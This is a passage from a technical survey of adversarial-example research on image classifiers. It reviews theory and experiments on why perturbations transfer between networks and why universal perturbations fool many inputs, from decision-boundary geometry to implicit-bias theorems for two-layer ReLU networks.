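This is hard to reconcile with the bit-eraser argument, under which ordinary networks trained on the same data should have erased the same bits and so should be good sources for each other. It fits the example with 1,000 measurements much better. An ordinary network may use hundreds of fragile cues, including many that other networks don't use, and an attack on it will change whichever are easiest to change. A little adversarial training removes the most fragile cues, so an attack has to change cues that other networks also rely on. The evidence is limited because all the sources had the same architecture.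 Also, without the cosine for pairs of unaltered images, it's hard to tell whether a value such as CLIP's 0.53 with an ordinary source reflects any shared features.

*Defense That Attacks*, the December 2025 study, provides a wider test with four source architectures and untargeted attacks. Its main result is the accuracy that target models retain on transferred examples. This needs to be compared with their accuracy on clean images, because adversarially trained targets are less accurate to start with. Averaging the clean accuracies that the study lists for each target gives:

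| Source and target | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source, ordinary target | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust source, ordinary target | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary source, robust target | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust source, robust target | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Robust source models produce attacks that transfer slightly better to ordinary targets and much better to robust ones than attacks from ordinary sources do. The study describes attacks between robust models as the strongest case, but attacks from a robust source do about the same damage to either kind of target (51 to 52 percentage points). The models were also robust only in a limited sense, since they were trained against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel and the attacks were eight times as large.

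The study describes the advantage of robust sources as independent of architecture, but its figures for related models include exceptions. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5% accuracy, while those made on a robust DenseNet-121 reduced it only to 12.0%. The ordinary source was also more effective between a small and a large EfficientNet (14.4% against 22.9%) and between a small and a large vision transformer (33.9% against 39.5%). When the source was a DenseNet and the target a vision transformer, the robust source was far more effective, reducing accuracy to 34.6%, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary source.

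This pattern suggests that ordinary networks of the same family share fragile cues that robust training would remove, while networks of different families share mostly sturdier cues. If so, shared training data explain only part of the transfer between ordinary models, since all these networks learned to classify ImageNet but which fragile cues they share seems to depend heavily on their design.

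### Do robust models converge?

One explanation for the strong transfer between robust models is that they all become nearly the same model. Jones and colleagues proposed this in 2022, after finding that robust networks trained on ImageNet had very similar internal representations. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested the idea with more datasets and four measures of similarity.

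As robustness increased, some parts of the networks became more similar and others did not. On the full ImageNet set, representations became more similar on all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend. But more robust models agreed less often with each other on the class of ordinary images.

The experiment most relevant to transfer used "inverted" images. The group started from a random image and changed it until one network's representation of it matched its representation of a chosen image from another class. This adds only the features that the network uses, so a second network will respond in the same way only if it uses those features too. On these images, more robust networks had more similar representations and predictions, on every dataset for which the group reported these results.

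So robust models seem to use increasingly similar features but make different predictions from them. Klabunde and colleagues traced the difference to the last layer. When they replaced the last layer of the robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the same representations, the networks' predictions matched more often than before, even though they were less accurate.

Klabunde and colleagues compared predictions and representations, not attacks, so the link to transfer is an inference. Their results are consistent with shared cues causing transfer, since an attack that changes features both models use can disturb both, even if their final layers then choose different wrong classes. The results are harder to reconcile with agreement as the cause. In the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, more disagreement on clean images means a weaker guarantee of shared perturbations, but robust models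 disagree more and their adversarial examples transfer better. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound, but it suggests that agreement doesn't drive transfer in practice.

### Redundant computation in vision transformers

A 2025 paper, *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, explicitly links redundancy to transfer, but it concerns a different kind of redundancy. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with many attention heads that work in parallel. Much of this computation is redundant, in that parts of it can be skipped or rearranged with little effect on the answer. Engineers usually exploit this redundancy to make the models faster, but the paper uses it to make attacks transfer better.

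The attack varies the source model as it computes the perturbation, for example by dropping some of the attention connections and shuffling the heads. Each gradient then comes from a slightly different network that still classifies images well, and a perturbation that works on all these variants is less likely to depend on the details of one. In the reported experiments, the attack transferred better than earlier attacks to a range of architectures.

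This shows that surplus computation in the *source* helps an attacker find perturbations that other models share. It works much like the attack by Liu and colleagues on four networks at once, except that the attacker gets the extra networks without extra work. It doesn't show that surplus information in the *target* makes those perturbations succeed. A network can have surplus computation without any surplus information, because repeating a computation adds nothing to label redundancy.

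## Why one perturbation can work on many inputs

A universal perturbation makes one model misclassify many inputs. This is a different puzzle from transfer, in which two models misclassify the same input. A network recognises a dog and a kettle by different patterns of pixels, so it isn't obvious that a single small change could make it misclassify both. Some explanations concern the shape of the network's decision boundary, the surface in input space on which two classes get equal scores. A rival explanation is that the network recognises something in the perturbation itself.

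### Building a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built their vectors one image at a time. Their algorithm starts with $v=0$ and goes through a set of images. If $v$ already changes the network's answer on an image $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the shortest extra step that takes $x_i+v$ across the boundary,

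$$\Delta v_i=\arg\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_i+v+r)\neq f(x_i),$$

adds this step to $v$, and pulls the result back inside the norm bound. It repeats this until $v$ changes the answer on a chosen share of the images.

The group used 10,000 ImageNet training images and a limit of 10 per pixel on the 0–255 scale. They then added each vector to 50,000 images that the algorithm had not used. The fooling rates, in per cent, were:

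| Network used to compute the vector | Same network | Five other networks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 42.1 to 71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 39.9 to 74.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2 to 46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 55.8 to 73.1 |
| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 53.6 to 73.5 |

The average over the 30 pairs of different networks is 52%. The highest rates are between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19. These figures count every changed answer, including those on images the network already got wrong, so they don't measure loss of accuracy.

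With only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the thousand classes, the algorithm found a vector that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images. Universal perturbations aren't unique. Shuffling the images gave different vectors for the same network, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 between any two.

### Boundary normals that repeat one another

The shortest perturbation $r(x)$ that changes the answer on $x$ meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it points along the boundary's normal there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these normals for many images as the columns of a matrix:

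$$N=\left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\;\cdots\;\frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

The singular values of $N$ measure how much its columns, the normals, share directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie along one line, so only one singular value is above zero. For unrelated normals, the singular values fall off slowly. CaffeNet's fell off quickly, so a few directions account for much of what the normals contain.

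To test whether this matters, the group added a random combination of the 100 leading directions to new images. It fooled the network on 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole input space and 85% for the universal perturbation. All three vectors had the same length, about 4% of a typical image's. Shared normals therefore explain part of the effect, but a random combination of these directions works much less well than a carefully chosen one.

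The 2016 paper describes this as redundancy in the geometry of the boundary. The word fits because the normal near one image largely repeats the normals near others. This differs from label redundancy, which depends on the entropy of a model's features on ordinary data. For example, a two-class linear classifier that is always right and whose only feature is the class has no label redundancy, yet the normal is the same everywhere on its boundary.

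The two kinds of redundancy can even pull in opposite directions. Suppose a feature extractor first reduces the image to $k$ weighted sums of its pixels. All the normals then lie in a space of at most $k$ dimensions, so they have to repeat more as $k$ gets smaller. More succinct features, which *One Bit Matters* associates with robustness, would in this case make it easier for one vector to work on many inputs. (This argument is analysis, not a published result.)

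### Flat and curved boundaries

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out what shared normals can guarantee. They assume that all inputs are equally far from the boundary, and that distance serves as the unit of length here. Suppose that the boundary is flat near each input, and that the part of each unit normal inside some $m$-dimensional subspace has length at least $1-\xi$. Then there is a vector $v$ of length at most

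$$\frac{\sqrt{em}}{\delta(1-\xi)}$$

such that either adding or subtracting $v$ changes the answer on at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs. The proof shows that a random vector of this length from the subspace achieves that share on average, so at least one vector must do as well.

A universal perturbation must have the same sign for every input, so relying on "either adding or subtracting" it is a weakness in the argument. With two equally common classes and a linear boundary, a fixed vector fools the classifier on only half of the inputs.

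The guaranteed length is also too great to explain the universal perturbations found in practice. The group reports that $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes. With $m=1{,}000$, $\xi=0$ and $\delta=0.15$, the bound is about 350 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise must be about 390 times that distance to fool an ImageNet network. The universal perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images was about a tenth as long as the random noise.

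A boundary that bends around the input solves both problems. Suppose that, in the plane containing the normal $r(x)$ and a perpendicular direction $v$, the region where the network gives its current answer lies inside a disc that touches the boundary at the point nearest to $x$. If the disc's radius is $R$ times the distance from $x$ to that point, a step along $v$ of $\sqrt{2R-1}$ times that distance takes the input out of the disc. For $R=100$, the step is about 14 times the distance. A step in the opposite direction works equally well, so the sign of $v$ no longer matters. If the boundary were flat, a step along $v$ would run parallel to it and never cross it.

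The theorem for curved boundaries has two conditions:

- Near almost every input, out to a distance $\rho$, a quadratic surface describes the boundary well enough that crossing it changes the answer.
- There is an $m$-dimensional subspace in which, for almost every input, a random direction $v$ has a probability of at least $1-\beta$ of giving a curvature of at least $\kappa$ in the plane of $r(x)$ and $v$.

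Then one fixed vector of length at most

$$\rho=\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac1{\sqrt\kappa}$$

changes the answer on at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of inputs. The normals don't have to resemble one another. What the inputs must share is a set of directions along which the boundary curves towards them.

The theorem also predicts that random vectors from this subspace will be universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, using CIFAR-10. They averaged the boundary's curvature over 100 training images and kept the most curved directions. Random vectors from these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, and were a fifth as long as random noise has to be to fool it on most images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals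 did much worse.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't quite establish the theorem's conditions, because the group showed that the curvature is positive on average and the theorem requires a minimum curvature for almost every input. They also found that the curved subspaces of two different networks overlapped far more than random subspaces would, and suggested that this is why universal perturbations transfer.

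Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, likewise found that different images largely share the curved directions. But the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily a model can be fooled on an input depends on the distance to the boundary, not the boundary's shape, and that curved boundaries aren't easier to attack in general. Shared curvature can therefore explain why the same vector works on many inputs, but not why the boundary is so close to them.

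### Shared directions with no limit on distance

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) tried to derive universality and transfer together. They call $v$ an adversarial direction for a classifier at an input if moving some distance along $v$, however large, changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

Their result for linear classifiers starts with a training set whose two classes, $y=\pm1$, a linear boundary can separate. Of all the classifiers that do so, the one with the widest margin has weights $w^*=\sum_i\alpha_iy_ix_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ is negative and $\sum_i\alpha_iy_i=0$. For any other classifier that gets the whole training set right, with weights $w$ and constant term $b$,

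$$w^\top w^*=\sum_i\alpha_iy_i\,(w^\top x_i+b)\;\ge\;\gamma\sum_i\alpha_i>0,$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $y_i(w^\top x_i+b)$ on the training set. Moving against $w^*$ therefore lowers the score of every accurate linear classifier.

This inequality covers transfer between models. Within one class, a perturbation automatically works across inputs, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

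Another theorem covers two linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same population. If the samples are large, the weights are bounded, and each classifier is confidently right on more than half of its own sample, the classifiers are very likely to share an adversarial direction that works on a large part of both samples.

The paper also wrongly claims that one step length works for all accurate linear classifiers and all training inputs. If one class is at $(-1,0)$ and the other is at $(1,0)$ and $(1,10)$, then $w^*$ is horizontal. A line through the origin that slopes slightly downwards still separates the classes, but the distance $(1,10)$ has to move left to cross it grows without limit as the line flattens.

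The result about other inputs is less trivial for neural networks, and it applies to two-layer ReLU networks whose output weights are all non-negative. In such a network, the inputs classified as −1 form a convex region, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The direction from any training input of class −1 to any training input of class +1 leads out of this region from the first input. Because the region is convex, the same direction must also lead out from every other point in it. The direction therefore works on every correctly classified input of class −1, for every network of this type that classifies the training set correctly.

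But moving an image of a 3 all the way to an image of a 7 produces a 7, so this theorem, like the one by Fawzi and colleagues, would hold even for networks that never make a mistake. It shows that inputs share directions, but not that a short step along them is enough to change the network's classification. Charles and colleagues leave limits on the perturbation's size to future work.

Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines on MNIST, each on its own 10,000 images. Attacks made on networks transferred to other networks and, less strongly, to the linear models. Attacks made on linear models did only slightly better than random noise against networks. This fits their proof that their adversarial direction for ReLU networks also works on linear classifiers, while a direction for linear classifiers can fail on ReLU networks. However, they made each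 perturbation for a single image, so the experiments test transfer between models but not whether one perturbation works on many images.

### The perturbation as a class pattern

On the geometric account, a universal perturbation moves images across boundaries that have similar shapes. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) propose instead that the network recognises a class in the perturbation and that the image acts as background noise (*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*).

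In one experiment, a network received an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two added together, and its scores for all classes were compared. With a universal perturbation designed to make VGG-19 answer "sea lion", the scores for the combination correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image. An ordinary perturbation, made for one image, showed the opposite pattern. Its scores had little in common with those for the combination, even though adding it to the image changed the network's answer. With untargeted universal perturbations, the combination's scores were still closer to the perturbation's than to the image's, but the difference was smaller.

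If images are only background, the attacker's choice of images for computing the perturbation shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues tested this with photographs from three collections other than ImageNet. GoogLeNet put 59.9% of ImageNet test images in the chosen class when the perturbation was computed on ImageNet, and between 58.9% and 60.0% when it was computed on the other collections. White images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to resemble photographs in some respects.

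This view also makes sense of a 2016 finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that GoogLeNet misclassified perturbed images from most classes as one of a few "dominant" labels. A pattern that pushes every image towards one class doesn't need a different sign for different inputs. With a thousand equally common classes, it could fool a network on up to 99.9% of images. The limit of one half applies only when there are two classes.

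The pattern seems to produce the answer "sea lion" mostly on the network that the attacker used. When Zhang and colleagues tried these perturbations on other networks, the perturbations changed the answer on 35 to 83% of images. But apart from transfer between VGG-16 and VGG-19, the answer was "sea lion" on at most 1.6%. One would expect this if networks respond strongly along similar directions but associate them with different classes.

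*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) measured how universal perturbations differ from ordinary ones, using targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. When enlarged, the universal perturbations contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as birds' heads, and the most recognisable patches were also the most effective on their own. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted horizontally or vertically, while the success rate of ordinary ones fell to the 10% expected by chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

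One might expect perturbations that look like birds to teach a network more about birds. Park and colleagues checked this by repeating the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learns only from perturbed images labelled with the attack's target class. With ordinary perturbations, the new network got 74.5% of normal test images right. With universal ones, it got 23.2%. They then varied how many images each perturbation had to work on:

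| Images per perturbation | 1 (ordinary) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy had already dropped when only two images shared each perturbation, though repetition might explain part of the low figures, since a network can learn to spot a fixed pattern without learning anything else. Universal perturbations also reached their target class less often on a second ResNet-18 and on VGG-16, for all ten classes.

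These results are hard to explain if transfer and universality have the same cause. Non-robust features explain transfer fairly well, but Park and colleagues found the least of them in the perturbations that work on the most images. Requiring a perturbation to work on every image seems to rule out many of the non-robust features that networks share.

### Evidence that perturbations are low-rank

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations have a low-rank structure, meaning that they need far fewer independent directions than the input has dimensions. Most of the evidence concerns one image at a time, so it doesn't confirm that different inputs share a few directions.

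The proof treats the network as linear near an image. The shortest perturbation is then a multiple of the difference between two gradients, one for the correct class's score and one for the closest competing class's score. A network with $C$ classes has only $C$ such gradients at any image, so the perturbation lies in a space of at most $C$ dimensions. But the gradients can differ between images, so a network could satisfy this theorem at every image and still have no universal perturbation.

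Their main measurement concerns another kind of rank. They treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixels and compared its singular values before and after an attack. On ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero. Attacks rebuilt from the top 20% of singular values had a median length of 2.44, compared with 2.27 for the originals. This suggests that the perturbations have a fairly simple spatial pattern. It doesn't show that perturbations for different images share a pattern, which the 2016 matrix of normals does test.

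Their attack is more relevant. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on gradients from one model, then used it to restrict the search for perturbations against a different model. In one ImageNet test, this reduced the median length of a successful perturbation from 10.55 to about 4. Directions learned from some images and one model therefore help with other images and another model, although they might share only a general smoothness.

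### The premise that redundancy would need

Wang and colleagues mention universality when they set out the problem in *One Bit Matters*, but they don't derive it. Deriving it from redundancy would require the added premise that some direction the model uses is unneeded for all inputs.

One perturbation can work on many inputs if it shifts the network's scores in the same way on all of them. Imagine a network that tells 1,000 equally common classes apart perfectly, with one extra input that is zero in all ordinary data but adds heavily to the score for "sea lion". A small increase in that input changes the answer on 99.9% of images. Label redundancy is zero in this example if we count the network's output as its features, so it isn't the cause.

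Real networks seem to satisfy the first half of the premise. The curvature experiments found directions to which a network responds in much the same way across most images. The second half, that these directions are unneeded, is doubtful. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Jetley and colleagues showed that networks are vulnerable along the same directions they use to achieve high accuracy. The relabelling experiment is also evidence against the second half. The new network's accuracy was 23.2%, but it should have been about 10% if universal perturbations carried no information about the class.

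A defender of the theory could reply that one network may depend on a direction that the task doesn't require, as with duplicate cues. This is possible, but networks seem to lose accuracy when they do without such directions. Adversarial training generally makes networks more resistant to universal perturbations too, and in Park and colleagues' experiments it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.7% to about 87%. That isn't a clean test, because adversarial training changes much more than the use of a few directions.

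Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues came closer to testing this directly in 2016. If a universal perturbation exploits a direction that isn't needed to classify any input, a network should be able to learn to ignore it. They trained VGG-F for five more epochs, adding one of ten universal perturbations to each image with probability one half. A newly computed perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. The later work on curvature suggests that this is because almost any random vector from the curved subspace works as a universal perturbation, so a network that has learned to resist ten of them is still vulnerable to the rest.

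## Deriving both properties from how networks are trained

The geometric explanations describe the shape of a trained network's decision boundary but do not explain why training produces that shape. Theoretical work that began in 2022 starts from the training method. It proves that, for small networks and simplified data, training produces a network that can be fooled on every training example by adding or subtracting one vector. The same vector fools every other two-layer network that the method could have produced from that data. This work comes closer than the other theories so far to deriving transferability and universality from a single cause.

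### Where gradient flow ends up

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, each of which reduces the loss. Gradient flow is an idealized version with infinitely small steps. If $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $L(\theta)$ is the loss on the training set, then

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta).$$

The theorems concern two classes, $y=\pm1$, and a network that classifies $x$ by the sign of its output $N_\theta(x)$. The loss for each example is either the exponential loss, $e^{-yN_\theta(x)}$, or the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yN_\theta(x)})$. Neither loss ever reaches zero, so even after the network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the outputs larger in magnitude, and the weights grow without limit. In the two-layer ReLU networks considered here, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number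 doesn't change any classification, so the classifications depend only on the direction of the weights.

Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that this direction has a special property. It satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the "maximum-margin problem":

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example.}$$

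This problem looks for the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. The KKT conditions are a test for possible solutions, which a network can pass without being the best one. For a hidden unit with input weights $w_j$ and output weight $v_j$, they imply

$$w_j=\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,v_j\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0.$$

Here $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if the unit is active on $x_i$, 0 if inactive, and a value in between if the unit is exactly at its threshold. Each unit's weights are therefore a weighted sum of training inputs. Units that favour the positive class add positive examples and subtract negative ones, and the other units do the reverse.

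Earlier theorems showed that small adversarial perturbations exist in networks with random weights, but training makes the weights far from random, and following them through training is difficult. The KKT conditions make it possible to prove things about trained networks without that step, because a proof that holds for every network meeting the conditions also holds for whichever one gradient flow reaches.

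### One vector for the whole training set

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, used this approach to prove that training can favour fragile networks. Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

- All $m$ training inputs have length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.
- Each class makes up at least a share $c>0$ of the examples.
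- The inputs are nearly orthogonal, and there aren't too many of them: $m\le\frac{d+1}{3(s+1)}$, where $s$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs.
- The network is a two-layer ReLU network, of any width, that satisfies the KKT conditions.

Then there is a vector

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i,\qquad\eta>0,\qquad\|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2m}}\right),$$

such that $N_\theta(x_i-z)\le-1$ for every positive example and $N_\theta(x_i+z)\ge1$ for every negative one.

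Vardi and colleagues connect this result to both transfer and universality. The same vector works on every training example, apart from its sign, which corresponds to universality. The vector also depends only on the training data, so it works on every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach from that data, whatever the width or starting weights, and an attacker with the data would not need a source model.

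The result matters because a network can classify such data robustly, but training doesn't find one that does. Another of their theorems shows that if no inner product between two inputs exceeds $\beta d$ in absolute value, for some constant $\beta<1$, then a two-layer network with at least $m$ hidden units can classify every training example correctly and resist all perturbations up to a length of $\frac{1-\beta}{4}\sqrt d$.

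### A worked example

A linear classifier shows why a sum of training examples makes such an effective attack, as Frei, Vardi and colleagues explain in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). Suppose there are $d=10{,}000$ input dimensions and $m=2{,}500$ training inputs, half in each class, all of length 100 and all orthogonal. (The numbers in this example are illustrative, not published results.) The theorem's limit for orthogonal data is 3,333 examples, so this data satisfies it. Take the classifier with weights

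$$w=\frac1d\sum_iy_ix_i.$$

The vector $w$ gives each training input a score of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, because the other 2,499 terms in the sum are zero. Its length is $\sqrt{m/d}=0.5$, so moving an input against $w$ lowers the score by half the distance moved. Adding a vector of length $2\sqrt{d/m}=4$ in that direction therefore changes the score of every positive example from $+1$ to $-1$, and subtracting the same vector changes the score of every negative example from $-1$ to $+1$.

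The perturbation is only 4% as long as the inputs, and a random vector of that length would typically change the score by about 0.02. The perturbation contains 0.08% of each training example, with the sign reversed for positive examples. Each of these 2,500 pieces changes the score by 0.0008, so together they change it by 2.

Because $w$ has the widest possible margin, no linear classifier is more robust on this data, but a ReLU network can be. The construction by Vardi and colleagues gives each training example its own hidden unit, with input weights $2x_j/d$, a bias of $-1$ and an output weight of $y_j$. Each unit has an activation of 1 on its own example and is well below its threshold on all others. No perturbation shorter than 50 can turn that unit off or turn another one on, so none can change the network's answer.

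The maximum-margin problem minimizes the weights, so it favours a different network. If we halve the input weights and remove the biases, every training example still gets an output of $+1$ or $-1$. But without the biases, which made the original network robust, every unit is exactly at its threshold on all the other examples, so a slight push can turn it on. Adding a vector of length 8, again proportional to $\sum_iy_ix_i$, changes the output on every positive example from $+1$ to $-1$, mostly by slightly activating all 1,250 units that favour the negative class.

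The proof for all KKT networks uses the same idea. Because each unit's weights are a sum of nearly orthogonal training inputs, subtracting $z$ lowers the input to every unit that favours the positive class and raises it for every unit that favours the negative class. Some of the units that favour the negative class may start below their thresholds, but the proof shows that they can't be far below. The first part of the step therefore brings them up to their thresholds, and the rest moves the output by at least 2.

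### Examples without any real cues

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on many more examples than their theorem allows, with up to 1,000 input dimensions and about 31,600 examples. In each case, at least 92% of the examples were on the margin or close to it, and a single small vector (again up to sign) changed the network's answer on all of those examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 hidden units made almost no difference.

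The inputs and labels in these experiments were random, with the inputs drawn from a sphere, so the networks had nothing general to learn and must have memorized the training examples. A second network trained on the same data should be vulnerable to the same vector. But for a network trained on a fresh sample, the sum $\sum_iy_ix_i$ would point in an unrelated direction, so the theorem gives no reason to expect transfer.

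The theorem thus has the same limitation as the bit-eraser argument, which also relies on shared training data.

### From training examples to clusters

Frei and colleagues solved this problem by assuming the data come from $k$ clusters. Each cluster has a centre $\mu^{(j)}$ of length $\sqrt d$ and a class $y^{(j)}$, and its members are scattered around the centre with standard deviation $\sigma\le1$ in each dimension. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, but inputs within a cluster can be similar, so the training set can be much larger than the number of dimensions.

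Given at least $k\ln^2d$ training examples, and some mild further conditions, every KKT network is very likely to be accurate on new data. It is also fragile. If each class has at least a share $c$ of the clusters, there is a vector

$$z=\eta\sum_jy^{(j)}\mu^{(j)},\qquad\|z\|=O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2k}}\right),$$

such that moving a new example $x$ to $x-yz$ changes the answer almost every time. This vector depends on the cluster centres and not on the particular training set. The result therefore covers networks that share no training examples, as long as their training sets come from the same population.

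For this data, there is also a robust two-layer network, with one hidden unit for each cluster, that resists perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$. A nearest-neighbour classifier would also be hard to fool if the clusters are tight. The theory thus suggests that a perturbation that works on these neural networks shouldn't transfer to a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same data.

The assumptions are hard to meet with realistic numbers of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, exactly orthogonal centres and very tight clusters ($\sigma=0.01$), the assumptions allow at most 26 clusters. With $\sigma=1$, even two clusters would need about 1.4 million dimensions. The assumptions also imply that a linear classifier could separate the classes. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, including cases where no linear classifier could separate the classes.

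### Feature averaging

The KKT conditions limit what a trained network can look like but don't fully describe it. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that, on clustered data like this, the network ends up close to a simple form in which each hidden unit responds to the average of all the clusters in one class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this in a slightly different setting. If $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the clusters in the two classes, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of their centres, the network approaches a multiple of

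$$f_{\mathrm{FA}}(x)=|J_+|\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_+^\top x)-|J_-|\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_-^\top x).$$

This network classifies ordinary data almost perfectly, but a perturbation of length around $\sqrt{d/k}$ causes it to misclassify nearly every input. A network that kept the clusters apart could resist perturbations on the order of $\sqrt d$.

The proof covers ordinary gradient descent run for a finite number of steps, but it requires exactly orthogonal centres, a fixed output layer and very small starting weights. It also requires the number of input dimensions to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$.

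Feature averaging explains more about transfer than the earlier theorems do. Those theorems show that two networks share a successful perturbation, but not that an attacker would find it by using the gradient of one of them. If two networks have learned the same averages, their gradients should also be similar, so a gradient attack on one should usually work on the other. This would also justify the assumption in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation that separately trained networks all come to resemble the same linear classifier.

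Li and colleagues tested feature averaging on synthetic data with ten clusters and on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into two groups of five and trained new final layers on top of a ResNet-18 already trained on the original ten classes. With two labels, each unit's weights correlated about equally with the features of all five classes in its group, whereas with all ten labels, the weights for each class correlated mainly with that class's features.

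This suggests fixing the problem by training the network on cluster labels and then combining its answers into two classes. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent then learns each cluster separately, and that the resulting two-class network is about as robust as possible. They also constructed a fragile network that classifies every cluster correctly, so cluster labels alone don't guarantee robustness. The fix also depends on gradient descent not arriving at that fragile network.

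They also trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, with either ten labels or two, and tested both on the two-class task, which for MNIST was telling odd digits from even ones. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained with ten labels were more accurate under attack. This supports the remedy, but it can't be a complete defence, because ImageNet networks learn to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog and are still easy to fool. The main experiments measured robustness and the pattern of the weights, but didn't test whether perturbations transferred between models or worked on many inputs.

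### How far the results reach

Like the theorem about flat boundaries, these results hold only "up to sign", which is weaker than universality. In the worked example, subtracting $z$ fools the network on every positive example but makes it more confident about the negative ones.

More classes might solve this problem. Suppose that the 2,500 orthogonal inputs in the worked example belong to ten classes of 250, and that a linear classifier's score for each class is $1/d$ times the inner product of the input with the sum of that class's training examples. Each input then scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. Adding a small multiple of the sum for one class raises that class's score on every input. A vector in this direction slightly longer than $\sqrt{10{,}000/250}\approx6.3$ moves all the other inputs into that class, so it fools the classifier on 90% of inputs without changing sign.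 This extension is unpublished analysis, but it also fits the dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found.

Other evidence from real networks fits the theory less well. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost orthogonal, whereas feature averaging implies they should be similar. In the theory, the same vector explains both universality and transfer, but Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred less well than ordinary ones when the attacker aimed for a particular class.

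One reason may be that the proofs cover only two-layer networks and orthogonal or nearly orthogonal data. The orthogonality condition is especially restrictive in the theorem by Vardi and colleagues, where it allows only about a dozen training examples for random inputs in 10,000 dimensions. They also give a version that applies the condition only to examples on the margin, but Frei and colleagues point out that it isn't clear in advance when those examples will satisfy it.

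Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested other limits of the theory. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, changed the activation function. They replaced the ReLU with a "polynomial ReLU", which gives a hidden unit the output

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A unit that points towards the average of 12 orthogonal clusters is at a wide angle to each, so with $p=3$ its response to each cluster is a twelfth of an ordinary ReLU's. A unit that points directly at one cluster keeps its full response to it, so training tends to separate the clusters.

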